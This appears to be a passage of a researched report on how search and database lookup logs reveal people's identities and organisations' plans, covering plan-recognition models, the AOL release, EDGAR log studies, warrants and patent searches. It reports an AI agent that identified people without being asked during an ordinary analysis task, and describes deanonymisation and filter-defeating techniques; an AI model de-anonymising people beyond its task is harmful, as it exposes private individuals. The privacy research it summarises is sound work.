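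In 2010, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, turned a related cost difference into a likelihood. Let O be the observed actions. Let c(G, O) be the lowest cost of reaching goal G with a plan that includes O, and c(G, not O) the lowest cost with a plan that does not. Then:

Δ = c(G, O) − c(G, not O)

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ))

Here e is the constant 2.718 (approximately), and the positive number β represents how strongly the person prefers efficient plans. The observer puts these likelihoods into Bayes' rule. Comparing against plans that avoid O gives a higher likelihood to goals that require the observed steps than to goals that merely allow them. Suppose somebody who can move only up, down or sideways takes one step up, and has three possible destinations, all higher up. A shortest route to any of them can begin with that step,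 but only the destination directly above has no equally short route that begins another way, so it becomes the most likely.

In research, each query is an action, and the observer could measure effort by the number of queries. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a bidder needs ten queries if it reads the change-of-control clauses and 13 if it pieces together the same information from elsewhere. A supplier checking the rival's credit needs six queries if it reads the clauses and four if it doesn't. Δ, the number of queries with the clauses minus the number without, is −3 for the bidder and +2 for the supplier. With β equal to 1, the likelihood of reading the clauses is about 0.95 for the bidder and 0.12 for the supplier, a ratio of about 8 in favour of a bid. Halving β reduces the ratio to about 3, so the result depends heavily on how strongly the observer thinks the asker avoids extra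 queries.

This model assumes that the person already knows the relevant facts about the world, which fits research poorly. *Goal Recognition over POMDPs* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2011) extends the approach to people who have to look for things. (A POMDP is a mathematical model of decisions made with incomplete information.) In the paper's example, a man wants item A, item B or both, with prior probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Item A is probably in drawer 1 and otherwise in drawer 2. Item B is probably in drawer 2, with only a 10% chance of being in drawer 1. After he opens drawer 1, then drawer 2, then drawer 1 again, the probabilities become 0.53 for A, 0.31 for B and 0.16 for both, because somebody looking for B would be unlikely to start with drawer 1.

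The software gets these figures by simulating many searches for each goal and counting the share that contain the observed steps in order. In tests with 10,000 simulations per goal, it ranked the true goal highest in 77% of the drawer problems when it was given 30% of the steps, and in 93% when it was given 70%. An observer could similarly give a copy of a research agent each candidate request many times and compare the copy's queries with the observed queries.

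Applying the method to research is harder than these tests suggest. An extra search takes an agent almost no effort, so a query that doesn't advance a goal is weak evidence against that goal. The dozens of redundant page visits that Jeong and colleagues found would confuse an observer who assumed that every visit served a purpose. Research also offers many equally easy routes to the same fact. The 2010 model compares only the best plan that includes the observed steps with the best plan that doesn't. If an agent could use any of four equally good sources, the model gives the observed one a likelihood of a half instead of a quarter.

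The observer must also know what the asker already knows. A pump maker that already has its rival's loan agreement has no reason to search for it, and an observer might wrongly treat the missing query as evidence against a bid. The 2011 paper assumes that the observer and the asker share the same model of the situation, except for the goal and, in one extension, the asker's initial beliefs. It leaves larger mismatches to future work.

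The usefulness of an answer may be a better guide to an agent's goal than the effort of finding it. *Value of Information* (2026) proposes that agents decide whether to ask their users a question by taking the expected benefit of deciding after hearing the answer and subtracting that of deciding now. An observer could apply this rule in reverse and favour goals for which the answer could change a decision. The change-of-control clauses could make a bidder abandon its offer or raise more money, but they would rarely change a supplier's decision to allow 30 days' credit.

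An observer can use a language model instead of hand-built descriptions of actions and the effort each one takes, because the model already contains much knowledge about how people pursue goals. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) tested leading models on standard goal-recognition problems without worked examples. Given only a few actions, the models tended to rule out too few goals, and more evidence did not help every model. The problems were formal puzzles, so the results may not apply to web searches, where a model's general knowledge is probably more useful.

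### Low base rates

Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 tests treated between two and 20 possible goals as equally likely, so each goal started with a probability of about 5% or more. Real plans can be much rarer. Suppose an observer watches 100,000 companies, ten of which are planning a takeover. The three-query pattern appears in the searches of 80% of the bidders and 0.2% of the others, which gives the same likelihood ratio of 400 as before. An observer who flags every company with this pattern will flag eight bidders and about 200 others. A flagged company has only about a 4% chance of planning a takeover, compared with 80% when the prior was 1%.

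An observer makes the base-rate error by ignoring the prior and treating the share of bidders who show the pattern as the chance that a company showing it is a bidder. This mistake is easy to make in hindsight. After a takeover, anyone who checks the buyer's old searches will probably find the pattern and think it revealed the plan, without seeing the 200 companies that made the same searches and no bid.

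A 4% chance can still be useful, because the observer has narrowed 100,000 companies to about 208 and can watch those more closely. To break even, a trader who bought shares immediately would need to gain at least 25 times as much from a correct guess as they would lose from a wrong one, but a journalist might need only a few phone calls to check a guess.

Observers can also improve the prior by building a profile of a user from many requests, which Liang and colleagues distinguish from recovering the intent of one request. An observer with a profile might know that the pump maker bought two smaller firms in the past three years, and so start from a higher probability than it would for an unknown visitor.

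### Routine monitoring, mixed tasks and decoys

Curiosity and routine monitoring weaken the evidence because they make the same queries more common among companies that aren't planning a bid. Suppose 10% of pump makers with no such plan routinely make all three lookups when checking on rivals. Even if every company planning a bid makes them too, the combined likelihood ratio cannot exceed 10, and a prior of 1% rises to at most about 9%. The observer would have to look for a break from the routine, such as an agent that normally checks twelve rivals every quarter and suddenly reads everything about one.

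An asker may also have several goals at once. Ramírez and Geffner handle this in the drawer example by listing "both items" as a separate goal, but ten goals that could be pursued in any combination would require a list of 1,023 possibilities. The observer may also not know which queries belong together. If one employee checks the rival's debts before selling it parts, while another reads merger rules for an unrelated purchase, an observer who sees a single company account could infer a plan that nobody has. The adversary in Gurung and colleagues' benchmark avoids this problem because it receives the complete stream of queries for one task at a time.

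Decoys are queries an asker sends to mislead observers. They break the assumption that people prefer efficient plans, and under the strict 2009 filter a single decoy could eliminate the true goal. An observer who expects decoys can allow for them by raising P(q | not G), but this weakens the conclusions. Suppose the pump maker's agent makes the same three lookups for its real target and for nine other companies. If the ten sets look alike and all ten companies seemed equally likely targets beforehand, an observer has only a one in ten chance of naming the right one. But the observer may still suspect that the pump maker wants to buy a company, and any extra attention the agent gives the real target will make the decoys easier to discount.

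## How search logs are traced back to people and organisations

The analyst in the takeover example knew that the searches came from the pump maker. Many logs don't name the sender, either because whoever keeps them has removed the names or because the requests came through an intermediary, but the searches themselves can still reveal who sent them.

### The AOL release of 2006

In August 2006 the research arm of AOL, a large American internet company, posted a file of its customers' searches on a public website for academics to use. *500k User Session Collection*, the description published with the file, lists 21,011,340 new queries from 657,426 users between 1 March and 31 May. Each line held a user number, the query, the time and, if the user had clicked on a result, the result's rank and the website's domain name. AOL had replaced each customer's identity with a number that stayed the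 same for all three months and sorted the file by that number, so anyone could read one person's searches from first to last.

The file was online for about a week before bloggers noticed it, according to MediaPost's *Search Snafu Triggers Complaint With FTC*. AOL took it down on 6 August, but people had already copied it, and some built websites for searching it.

Three days later, the New York Times reporters Barbaro and Zeller (2006) named one of the users in *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749*. The user had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for several people with the surname Arnold, and for homes sold in a nearby subdivision called Shadow Lake. The reporters used these searches and phone listings to find Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn. When a reporter read her some of the searches, she confirmed that they were hers.

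AOL apologised and called the release a mistake. Its chief technology officer resigned on 21 August, and AOL reportedly dismissed two other employees. The company said it couldn't warn the affected customers because it had picked them at random and scrambled their identities. Lawsuits followed, and in May 2013 a federal court in Virginia gave final approval to a settlement with up to $5 million in cash payments, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court OKs $7.3 Million Class Settlement With AOL* (2013).

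### Why numbers did not hide the searchers

Each of Arnold's searches could have come from many people. Anyone in Lilburn with a garden might look for a landscaper, and anyone might look up someone named Arnold. The user number showed that one person had made all of these searches, so the reporters could look for somebody who fitted every one.

Suppose a town has 12,000 adults and one in 1,000 has the surname Arnold. People often look up their own relatives, so a user who searches for several Arnolds is quite likely to be an Arnold. That leaves about 12 candidates. If one household in ten is in or near the subdivision, only one or two candidates remain, and a phone call can identify the user.

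Some users had typed more direct clues to their identity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, searched the file for text formatted like personal identifiers and sent the counts to the Federal Trade Commission. Its *Request for Investigation and Complaint for Injunctive Relief* lists apparent Social Security numbers from 106 users, phone numbers from 3,739 and street addresses from 4,099. Each group was less than 1% of the users in the file, and a phone number in a search may belong to a business rather than the user. World Privacy Forum's *AOL Releases The Unfiltered Search Histories Of 657,000-Plus Users* (2006) pointed out that people who never typed such details could still be identifiable from combinations of other searches.

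Nobody established how many of the users could be identified. Search Engine Watch reported in *Class Action Lawsuit Filed Against AOL Over Search Data Release* that only Arnold had been positively identified when the first class action was filed. It expected that others could be identified, but that many could not.

Disguising the words in a search log as well as the names doesn't fully protect it. One method replaces each word with a fixed code, but the codes for common words then appear often too. Researchers have used how often each code appears to recover part of the text, according to *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026).

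### Google search data without user numbers

A later European dispute concerned whether removing user numbers altogether would prevent searches from being traced. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google's parent company, Alphabet, to share anonymised search data with competing search engines. In July 2026 the European Commission set out how Alphabet must anonymise the data.

Alphabet has to remove user identifiers and exact times, but each record keeps the query, the day, the language, the type of device, the URLs of the results and the user's approximate location. At least 1,000 signed-in users must share each combination of language, device and location. A filter removes unusually long queries and those with names, addresses or other words that fewer than 50 signed-in users have searched for in the past 13 months.

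Sánchez, Manzanares-Salor and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *Anonymous in Name Only*, examined six months of data that Alphabet had treated in this way. In the Irish data, 24% of records had a combination of query, language, device and location that appeared only once. Adding the date raised the share to about 44%. The filter missed these combinations because it checks the parts of a query separately. For example, a rare full name can pass if the first name and surname are each common enough.

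The researchers then searched for the words "my name" and found hundreds of full names in the Irish data and several thousand in the Spanish data. They identified dozens of private individuals by combining names with birth years and locations.

The researchers could also link some searches without a user number. Every Irish property has its own postcode, called an Eircode, and somebody who asks for directions from one Eircode to another often lives at the first. Dozens of Eircodes were each the starting point in several queries, so the researchers could link those queries and see where the residents were going. They could also link queries by language. In one week's data, several rarely used languages each appeared on only one day, which suggested that the queries in each language came from one visitor or a small group travelling together.

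Sánchez and colleagues also describe how an attacker could defeat the filter for a chosen target. The attacker searches for the target's email address from 50 accounts, which would require 13 phone numbers because Alphabet allows four accounts per number. The address is then common enough to pass the filter, and it stays on the approved list for five years. Any later query containing the address, apart from the attacker's own, probably comes from the target. A competitor could presumably do the same with the code name of a company's unreleased product.

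The Commission argues that an outsider who sees a name in a query can't tell who typed it, and that guessing it was the named person would be wrong more than 99% of the time. That may be true of names in general, but it is a weak defence for queries that begin "my name". The Commission also relies on contracts that forbid recipients to identify anyone. It had rejected Alphabet's stricter proposal to release a query only if at least 30 like it existed, because too much useful data would be lost. Alphabet therefore has an interest in the result, and it supplied the data for the test. A unique record also doesn't necessarily identify a person, since a one-off question about pump seals may fit thousands of engineers. The dozens of identifications prove that the method can fail but don't show how often it would.

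### Browsing habits and language models

An observer who sees only the names of the websites a person visits may recognise them by their browsing habits. Elsaghbini, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprinting and Navigation Prediction in Web Browsing*, used records of 2,140 people's browsing in October 2018. They split the records into short bursts of activity, trained several models on 80% of the bursts and used them to match each remaining burst to a person. The best model, a neural network, was right 89.8% of the time, compared with less than 0.05% for random guessing.

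An outside observer would probably attribute bursts less accurately than the models did. The researchers split the bursts into training and test sets at random, so a test burst could come from minutes before or after a training burst. They call their result an upper bound for this reason. The models also received demographic details about each person and a comparison between each burst and the same person's previous one. An observer with an anonymous burst would not know which burst came before it, and would also need earlier, labelled records of every candidate.

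Language models need less preparation, because they can read a search history and search the web for its author. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) applied an agent built on Google's Gemini model to the AOL file. They removed histories in which users had plainly identified themselves, for example by searching for their own names. From the rest, they chose 40 with repeated searches about the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests. The agent inferred a rough profile from each history and searched public sources for someone who matched.

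It produced ten identities that the researchers, checking by hand, could support with public evidence. That one-in-four success rate doesn't apply to ordinary users, because the researchers picked promising histories. Nobody confirmed these matches the way Arnold had confirmed hers. Even so, a written instruction is now nearly enough to do work that took two reporters in 2006.

Another experiment in the same paper tested whether an agent would identify people without being asked. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 named the right person in 16 of 20 artificial cases with an ordinary analysis task. Telling the agent to respect privacy made it identify people less often but also made it worse at its task.

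Other experiments used people's writing or speech instead of searches. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) report in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that an agent with internet access identified users of the discussion site Hacker News with high precision. *AgentDoxx* (2026) found that three freely downloadable models could name the people behind 15% to 28% of anonymised transcripts using only what the models had learned in training.

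### How an organisation is identified

Organisations are often easier to identify than people. The regional registries that allocate internet addresses publish the name of whoever holds each block, and many large companies, universities and government departments hold their own. If the pump maker does, the rival can take an address from its own website's access log, look it up on a registry's public search page and find the pump maker's name. Researchers have used such records to identify investment firms in a securities regulator's download logs. A smaller company usually uses addresses held by its internet provider, so the registry lists the provider instead.

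If the address doesn't identify the searcher, the subject matter may. A search for pump seals could come from any factory, but a log that also includes searches about casting pump housings, pump safety standards and the prices of competing models probably belongs to a pump maker. A country may have only a few dozen pump makers, so the observer has far fewer candidates to check than when looking for one adult in a small town of thousands.

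The names of products and competitors can shorten the list of candidates further. A company's staff look up their own product's faults, reviews and part numbers more often than most outsiders do. They also research their company's rivals for comparison, so a name missing from the log can be as revealing as one that appears in it. If a log contains detailed research on 11 of the country's 12 largest pump makers, the twelfth is a good guess for the company behind the searches. However, an investor who already knew the twelfth company well might leave it out too.

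Similarly, in some of the AOL search histories that Ko and colleagues' agent solved, searches about business licences and private web domains matched entries in public registers, which led to the person behind the business.

### Warrants for search terms

A keyword warrant requires a search company to identify the accounts or network addresses used to search for a given term during a set period. Police usually begin with a suspect and ask for that person's records, but with a keyword warrant they begin with the search and look for the person who made it. The company has to check everyone's searches to find the few that match.

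In August 2020, arsonists set fire to a house in Denver and killed five members of a Senegalese family. Police obtained a warrant for everyone who had searched Google for the address in the previous 15 days. Google found eight accounts, which led investigators to three teenagers. In *People v. Seymour* (2023), the Colorado Supreme Court ruled that the state's constitution protects a person's search history, even when only an IP address connects it to them. The court assumed that the warrant was defective because the police had no grounds to suspect any particular account holder. It still allowed the evidence because the officers had acted in good faith, and it took no position on such warrants in general.

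Pennsylvania's highest court was less protective in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, a rape case. Google told police that someone had searched for the victim's address twice a few hours before the attack, and police traced the network address to John Kurtz. The court upheld his conviction in December 2025. According to the lead opinion, people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in ordinary searches that they have done nothing to protect, which suggests that police might not need a warrant to obtain them. Neither ruling binds courts in other states.

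A matching search doesn't show why somebody made it. An arsonist might look up a house before a fire, but so might a guest, a delivery driver or a resident checking its value. If one of eight account holders set the fire and nothing else distinguishes them, each has a one in eight chance of being the arsonist. Thelma Arnold's search history included "hand tremors", "dry mouth" and "bipolar", which a reader could easily have assumed were about her own health, but she told Barbaro and Zeller that she routinely looked up medical conditions for her friends.

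### Shared agent accounts

A user number in the AOL search logs usually stood for one person or household, but a company's agent account can mix the searches of hundreds of employees, which makes each employee harder to pick out.

A company becomes easier to identify when its agent sends its searches through one account. Its employees might once have spread those searches over several search engines and home connections. Now the search service can read the searches for product names, rivals and technical questions together. Research groups have also begun to publish logs of agents' searches.

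When an AI company sends all its customers' searches through its own account, the account number doesn't show which searches came from the same customer. A distinctive term can still link several queries, as the Eircodes did. An internet provider might also infer some of a user's traits from the traffic of an agent that runs on the user's own device.

If an AI company pools its customers' queries, the search company could respond to a keyword warrant only by naming the AI company. The police would then have to ask the AI company which customer's task produced the query. That customer may never have typed the search term. For example, someone might ask an agent to compare recent house sales in a neighbourhood, and the agent might look up a particular address. A warrant for searches of that address could then identify the customer, even if they never saw the address.

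## What public-record lookups have revealed about investors, regulators and inventors

If the pump maker's rival is listed on an American stock exchange, its accounts and main loan agreements are probably on EDGAR, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) free database of company filings. The SEC has published logs of who read those filings, with part of each reader's network address disguised. Economists have used the logs to work out which companies particular investors and government agencies were interested in, and what some of the investors did next.

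### How researchers identified EDGAR's readers

Researchers at the University of Notre Dame requested the logs in 2013 under the Freedom of Information Act, and the SEC then began posting them online. The SEC's *EDGAR Log File Data Sets* (2015), a page the agency still updates, lists logs from January 2003 to June 2017 and from May 2020 to June 2025. The logs for the period in between are no longer available.

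Each line of the first set shows the reader's internet address, the time and the filing. An older-style address consists of four numbers between 0 and 255. The SEC kept the first three and replaced the last with three letters, so an address might appear as 24.145.236.jcf.

Chen, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *IQ from IP*, found a way to reverse this. A given number always became the same three letters, and the researchers had logs from another busy website that showed full addresses. If 1.1.1.aaa had visited the SEC and 1.1.1.111 had visited the other site, they counted one match between "aaa" and 111. After all the matches were counted, 236 of the 256 letter codes had a best match that no other code shared, and the researchers worked out the remaining 20 by elimination. They then used a commercial directory to identify the organisation holding each address, and compared the names with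 a list of large investors that report their shareholdings to the SEC, which identified 779 institutions.

Some firms could be identified without any decoding. Crane, Crotty and Umar (2018), in *Do Hedge Funds Profit from Public Information?*, point out that hedge funds often register all 256 addresses that begin with the same three numbers. The last number then shows only which of the firm's connections was used, so the researchers ignored it. Their sample contains 557 hedge funds, including Renaissance Technologies and AQR.

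These methods miss many readers, including funds that use their internet provider's addresses or read the filings on a Bloomberg terminal. Researchers also try to remove automated traffic. The Notre Dame group discards any address that downloads 50 or more filings in a day, and its filters cut more than 15 billion records to about 220 million. Such filters could also discard an AI agent working through a long list of filings, although a rival looking for signs of a takeover would have good reason to keep its records.

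Few readers remain once automated traffic is excluded. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that investors requested the average listed company's annual report only about 28 times immediately after its publication. A single visit from a competitor or an investment bank can therefore stand out. They also cite a study which found that when the same user looked up several companies in a row, those companies tended to be similar businesses. An observer could therefore learn which companies a reader was comparing without knowing who the reader was.

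### Activist investors and the funds that seemed to know their plans

An activist investor buys a stake in a company and then presses for changes, such as new directors or a sale of the business. Under the rules in force during the study described here, an investor who acquired more than 5% of a company and intended to influence it had ten days to disclose the stake in a filing called Schedule 13D. The share price usually jumps when the filing appears, so anyone who learns of the stake during those ten days can make money.

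Flugum, Lee and Souther (2023), in *Shining a Light in a Dark Corner*, searched the EDGAR logs for outsiders who seemed to know about activ

investors' campaigns in advance. They describe a real case with invented names and slightly altered dates and prices. On 9 October 2015, somebody using an IP address at AAA Group, an investment firm, downloaded the accounts of Industrial Corp, which nobody at that address had looked up for months. Three days later, the activist fund John Doe Management disclosed a 6.9% stake in Industrial Corp, and the shares rose 10.9% the next day. Less than a year later, somebody at the same address suddenly started looking up a medical-devices company, three days before John Doe disclosed a stake in it. AAA Group did not seem to anticipate any other activist's campaigns.

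To find out how common this was, the researchers collected 1,286 campaigns by 236 activists between 2005 and June 2017. They left out companies that had recently announced a merger or were already fighting over board seats, because such events attract readers anyway. For each campaign, they listed the addresses used to open the target's annual report, quarterly reports or shareholder-voting documents between the day the activist passed 5% and the day before the disclosure.

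They called an address suspicious if it met three conditions:

- It had looked up at least two targets of the same activist during these windows.
- It had not looked up the target in question during the previous 50 days.
- It belonged to an investment manager or investment bank that was not part of the campaign.

On average, about 38 addresses accessed a target's filings during the window, but very few met all three conditions. Ninety campaigns, or 7%, had at least one suspicious address, and 69 of those had exactly one.

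In these campaigns, daily trading volume in the target's shares during the window was higher by 0.3% to 0.5% of all the company's shares, or 36% to 59% of an average target's normal volume. The researchers could match the owners of suspicious addresses to quarterly shareholding reports in 51 campaigns, and these owners were about 15% more likely than other institutions to have increased their holdings. The share price rose by about 4% over the three days around the disclosure, so anyone who had bought beforehand would have made a quick profit.

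Flugum and colleagues think the activists probably tipped off the other funds on purpose. A friendly fund could buy shares before the price rose and then vote with the activist. The activists' trading fits this explanation. They bought an average of 0.34% of the target's shares per day before the first suspicious lookup and 0.13% per day after it. Purchases after the lookup made up only about 5% of the stake they eventually disclosed, so a leak at that point would have cost them little.

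Campaigns with a suspicious address were also about four percentage points more likely to lead to a formal contest for shareholders' votes within six months. Once a contest had begun, the activist in these campaigns was 16 to 17 points more likely to win a board seat or achieve another stated goal. Only four of the outside funds had to publish how they voted in such a contest, and all four supported the activist.

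Nobody saw a tip being passed, however, and the researchers accept that the outside funds could have learned of the campaigns in other ways. Some firms specialise in spotting activists early from signs in the market, but such a firm would probably notice more than one activist, and lookups from the suspicious addresses covered only about 0.1% of the targets of activists with no link to those addresses. A broker who handled the activist's purchases might also have told another client, but the trading results were similar when the researchers removed pairs of funds known to share a main broker.

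The activist's buying alone could also have raised trading volume and drawn attention to the company. To check this, the researchers looked at activists who had already reported a passive stake of at least 5% and so did not need to buy that block. Volume was still higher when a suspicious address was present, but there were only eight such campaigns.

Some of the 90 are probably coincidental. The researchers repeated their search for suspicious addresses in two sets of comparison windows, one for the same companies a year earlier and the other for similar companies that activists had not targeted.

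| Window searched | Cases with a suspicious address | Share of 1,286 |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the activist's disclosure | 90 | 7.0% |
| Same company, one year earlier | 36 | 2.8% |
| Similar company that was not a target | 15 | 1.2% |

If chance matches were equally common before real disclosures, they would explain between 15 and 36 of the 90 campaigns. The upper figure may be an overestimate, because in ten of the 36 cases the activist already held a smaller stake a year earlier, and some readers may have been following the activist's investments. The addresses found in the comparison windows showed no unusual trading, which suggests that at least some of the original 90 matches reflect real knowledge.

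The figures also suggest that the pattern alone would have been of limited use to an outsider watching EDGAR at the time. It was between 2.5 and 6 times as common before a real campaign as in the comparison windows. The sample contains about three campaigns every ten days, so someone watching 4,000 listed companies would start with a probability of less than 0.1% that any particular company was about to be targeted. Seeing the pattern would raise this only to about 0.4%, even using the higher ratio of 6.

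An observer who already knew that AAA Group's lookups tended to come just before John Doe's disclosures would predict those disclosures better. Flugum and colleagues found that sudden lookups by suspicious addresses were significantly more likely than other readers' lookups to come in the ten days before a disclosure by a linked activist. Part of this difference follows from the definition, since an address counted as suspicious only if it had made at least two such lookups. A fairer test would use early campaigns to identify the pairs of addresses and activists, then try to predict later campaigns.

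Still, the case of AAA Group shows that one party's lookups can expose another party's plan. Even if John Doe had never used EDGAR, its interest in Industrial Corp would still have shown up in AAA Group's downloads. The pump maker has the same problem with its banks and lawyers, who will look up the rival as soon as they hear of the bid.

### Fund managers' lookups and their later trades

Directors and senior executives of American companies must report trades in their own company's shares, and the reports appear on EDGAR. Chen and colleagues studied which of these reports large investors read between 2004 and 2015. The investors tended to return to the same companies. An institution that downloaded one of a company's reports in one quarter was 41 percentage points more likely to do so again in the next. The usual rate for a company in an institution's portfolio was 4.8%.

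The institutions often traded in the same direction as the executives they followed. One fund manager downloaded a report of an unusually large sale by a director the day after the report appeared. The next day he sold many of his fund's shares in the company, and the share price fell by nearly 28% over the following quarter. Shares that institutions bought after an executive they followed had bought did better than other institutional purchases by about 3% per quarter, after adjustment for risk. Shares that institutions sold after such an executive had sold did worse than other institutional sales by about 1.9% per quarter.

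Crane and colleagues compared whole hedge funds rather than single trades. Funds that had looked at any EDGAR filing in a given month earned higher returns the next month than funds that had not, by about 1.5% per year after adjusting for risk. Individual funds also did better after months when they used EDGAR than after months when they didn't, so the result can't be fully explained by better funds reading more filings.

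The hedge funds' lookups also predicted events at the companies they researched. Funds visited a company's filings more often before it announced something important outside its regular reports, and before its share price rose sharply. They visited its annual and quarterly reports more often before news of new borrowing, bankruptcy, credit rating changes, and legal or regulatory action. Crane and colleagues conclude that the funds already had some private information, not necessarily obtained illegally, and used the public filings to make sense of it. If so, an observer who sees a lookup could infer that a well-informed investor suspects something, but couldn't tell what it is.

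In both studies, the measured profits went to the funds that did the research. To profit by watching them, an outsider would have needed to see the lookups before the price moved. The SEC posted the logs every quarter with a six-month delay, according to Chen and colleagues, while the Notre Dame group put the usual delay at about a year. In the daily trading records that Chen and colleagues had for 91 of the institutions, nearly half of the trades that followed an executive's came within 30 days of it. A sizeable part of the gain came in the first few days and weeks, so anyone waiting for the published logs would have missed it.

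Old logs may still be useful because the institutions' habits last. A log from last year could show that a successful fund always looks up a particular executive's reports. An observer could watch for that executive's next report, which is public within days, and guess what the fund will do. Neither study tested this strategy. But Crane and colleagues mention in a footnote that an institutional investor told them it had used the EDGAR logs and patterns of access to develop trading strategies. They don't name the investor or report whether the strategies made money. The footnote is the only sign in these studies that anyone outside a university used the logs to trade.

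The delay also applies only to people who rely on the published files. The SEC can read its own logs immediately, and a fund's internet provider can see the fund contacting the SEC's website as it happens. A search service or data company that holds live records of its customers' research is therefore much better placed than these economists were to act before a customer does.

### The SEC's and the tax authority's own lookups

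Government agencies also read EDGAR, and knowing which companies interest them would be valuable to investors. *Undisclosed SEC Investigations* (2020) examined every SEC investigation closed between 2000 and 2017. The investigations tended to precede a substantial decline in the company's performance, but only 19% of the companies initially disclosed them. Trading by company insiders rose sharply when an investigation began, and the increase came from executives rather than independent directors. An outsider who could detect the SEC's interest from its lookups would therefore have information that most of these companies initially withheld.

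Researchers could recognise visits to EDGAR by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, from its IP addresses, even with the last number disguised. *IRS Attention* (Bozanic, Hoopes and colleagues, 2017) used these visits to track which companies the agency was reading about. None of the data came from the IRS, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives.

*IRS monitoring of tax disclosures* (2014), by the law firm Parker Poe, described the findings to companies. The IRS paid more attention to large companies, those with foreign profits and those with past losses they could set against tax. It also looked for signs of tax avoidance, such as a low rate of tax actually paid. Its downloads fell at lunchtime. A company could use this information to guess whether its next annual report was likely to attract the agency's attention, though the study described general patterns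 and did not warn any particular company that it was being watched.

The logs also showed that the IRS looked up more filings after a new accounting rule made companies publish more about their uncertain tax positions. It looked up fewer after a later rule required companies to report such positions to the IRS privately. Bozanic and colleagues found that after the second rule, companies published more about their taxes and changed what they wrote, perhaps because they had less to lose by publishing details the IRS already had.

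The SEC's own lookups are harder to study, partly because its staff sometimes reached EDGAR by a route that the logs did not record. *The Effect of Audit Failure on SEC Monitoring of Peer Firm's Disclosure*, an undated draft by Liu, uses the periods when these lookups are visible. In those periods, the SEC looked up a company more often if it had corrected its past accounts, made a loss, had a volatile share price or received a lot of press coverage. When one client of an audit office had to revise its earnings downwards, the SEC also looked up the office's other clients more often over the following weeks. An observer could read these lookups as a sign that the SEC suspected problems in the auditor's other work.

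Liu's weekly estimates were all positive, but some were too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and the draft does not appear to have been peer reviewed. The SEC must review every listed company's filings at least once every three years, so many of its lookups are routine. A lookup is noticeable because the SEC did not look up a given company in nearly 80% of the weeks in Liu's data, but it is not good evidence of an investigation.

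Crane and colleagues also mention a study that identified lookups by the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) and the federal agency that insures bank deposits. Depositors could worry if they saw soon enough that either agency was repeatedly looking up one bank's filings.

The SEC's second set of logs leaves out all searches from its own IP addresses, so outsiders cannot use it to work out which companies the SEC was reading about. The SEC says the two sets differ partly because some data no longer exists and partly because the Freedom of Information Act protects some of it, but it does not explain why it removed its own searches.

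An agency can also leave other traces. *Watching the Watchdogs* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) describes a study that used location data from phones linked to the SEC to detect visits to companies' headquarters. In the three months after a visit, the company's shares fell by an average of 1.4% to 1.94% relative to the market. They fell even at companies that never faced enforcement action. Well-connected investors may have heard about the visits and sold, or the visits may have led companies to correct questionable accounts. In the second case, an investor would benefit from knowing about the SEC's interest early, even if no other investor ever learned of it.

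### Freedom-of-information requests

An agency learns much more from a Freedom of Information Act request than from a search, because the requester gives a name and describes the records wanted. Agencies log these requests, and many publish the logs, which typically list the date, the requester and a short description. Journalists read them for story ideas, and a company can read them to find out who has been asking about it.

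Suppose the pump maker asks a safety regulator for its inspection reports on the rival's main factory. Once the regulator publishes its request log, the rival can see the pump maker's name beside its own. The request alone would not reveal the bid, because a competitor, a customer or an injured worker's lawyer might also ask for safety reports. A second request about pollution on the same site would point more strongly to a bid, since a buyer might have to pay for the cleanup. If the pump maker had a law firm or a specialist agency make the requests, the log would usually show the intermediary's name instead, though this may not hide the bid well if the law firm is known for takeovers.

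Investors also use such requests. According to Crane and colleagues, a 2017 study by Gargano, Rossi and Wermers showed that funds trade profitably on Food and Drug Administration information available through freedom-of-information requests. The agency decides which medicines may be sold in the United States, so its records can affect the value of a drug company. The study shows that the answers are valuable, but it does not establish that anyone made money by reading the request log and copying the funds, although a request from a successful drug investor would be an obvious clue.

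Timing limits what rivals can do with these logs. If an agency publishes its log months after a request arrives, the requester may already have traded or dropped the idea. But an agency can also take months to answer, so a rival could sometimes see the request before the requester gets the records.

### Patent searches

An inventor usually has to search earlier patents, scientific papers and products, known as prior art, before applying for a patent, because a patent office will refuse an invention that somebody has already described. This search normally happens when the invention is most vulnerable, because the inventor hasn't filed yet and most countries give priority to the first person to file.

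A thorough search can reveal the invention almost completely. Suppose an engineer at the pump maker has designed a seal that uses a ceramic coating and a small magnet to stop leaks at high temperatures. A search for "pump seal high temperature" would reveal little, because thousands of engineers work on that problem. But the combination may be new even if each part is old, so the engineer also has to search for the coating and the magnet together. If that search returns nothing, whoever runs the database learns the idea and that nobody seems to have patented it. Later searches for particular coatings or magnet positions would reveal more details.

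Patent offices normally keep a new application secret for 18 months and then publish it. A competitor that could read the engineer's searches would therefore learn about the seal at least 18 months earlier. It could not lawfully patent an invention taken from someone else, but it could file first on an improvement, such as a better way of attaching the magnet. It could also start developing a rival seal or decide that its own project was no longer worth the money.

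How much an inventor exposes depends on who does the searching. A professional search firm receives a full description of the invention, but usually under a contract that requires secrecy. A free patent website receives only the search terms, but its operator may have made no such promise to the user. The site's policy determines whether it keeps those terms and for how long. An inventor can reduce the risk by searching for the separate parts through different services, though somebody eventually has to check the combination. Patent databases are also an obvious use for private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that would let an inventor fetch a record without revealing to the database's operator which one it was.

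AI tools make the search easier but tend to need a fuller description of the invention. In April 2024 guidance, the US Patent and Trademark Office warned patent lawyers and agents that entering details of an invention into an AI system to search for prior art could disclose confidential information to outsiders. The engineer might paste the whole design into a research agent and ask whether it is new. The model provider would receive the design, and the agent would send different combinations of the design's features to several databases, each of which could keep a record.

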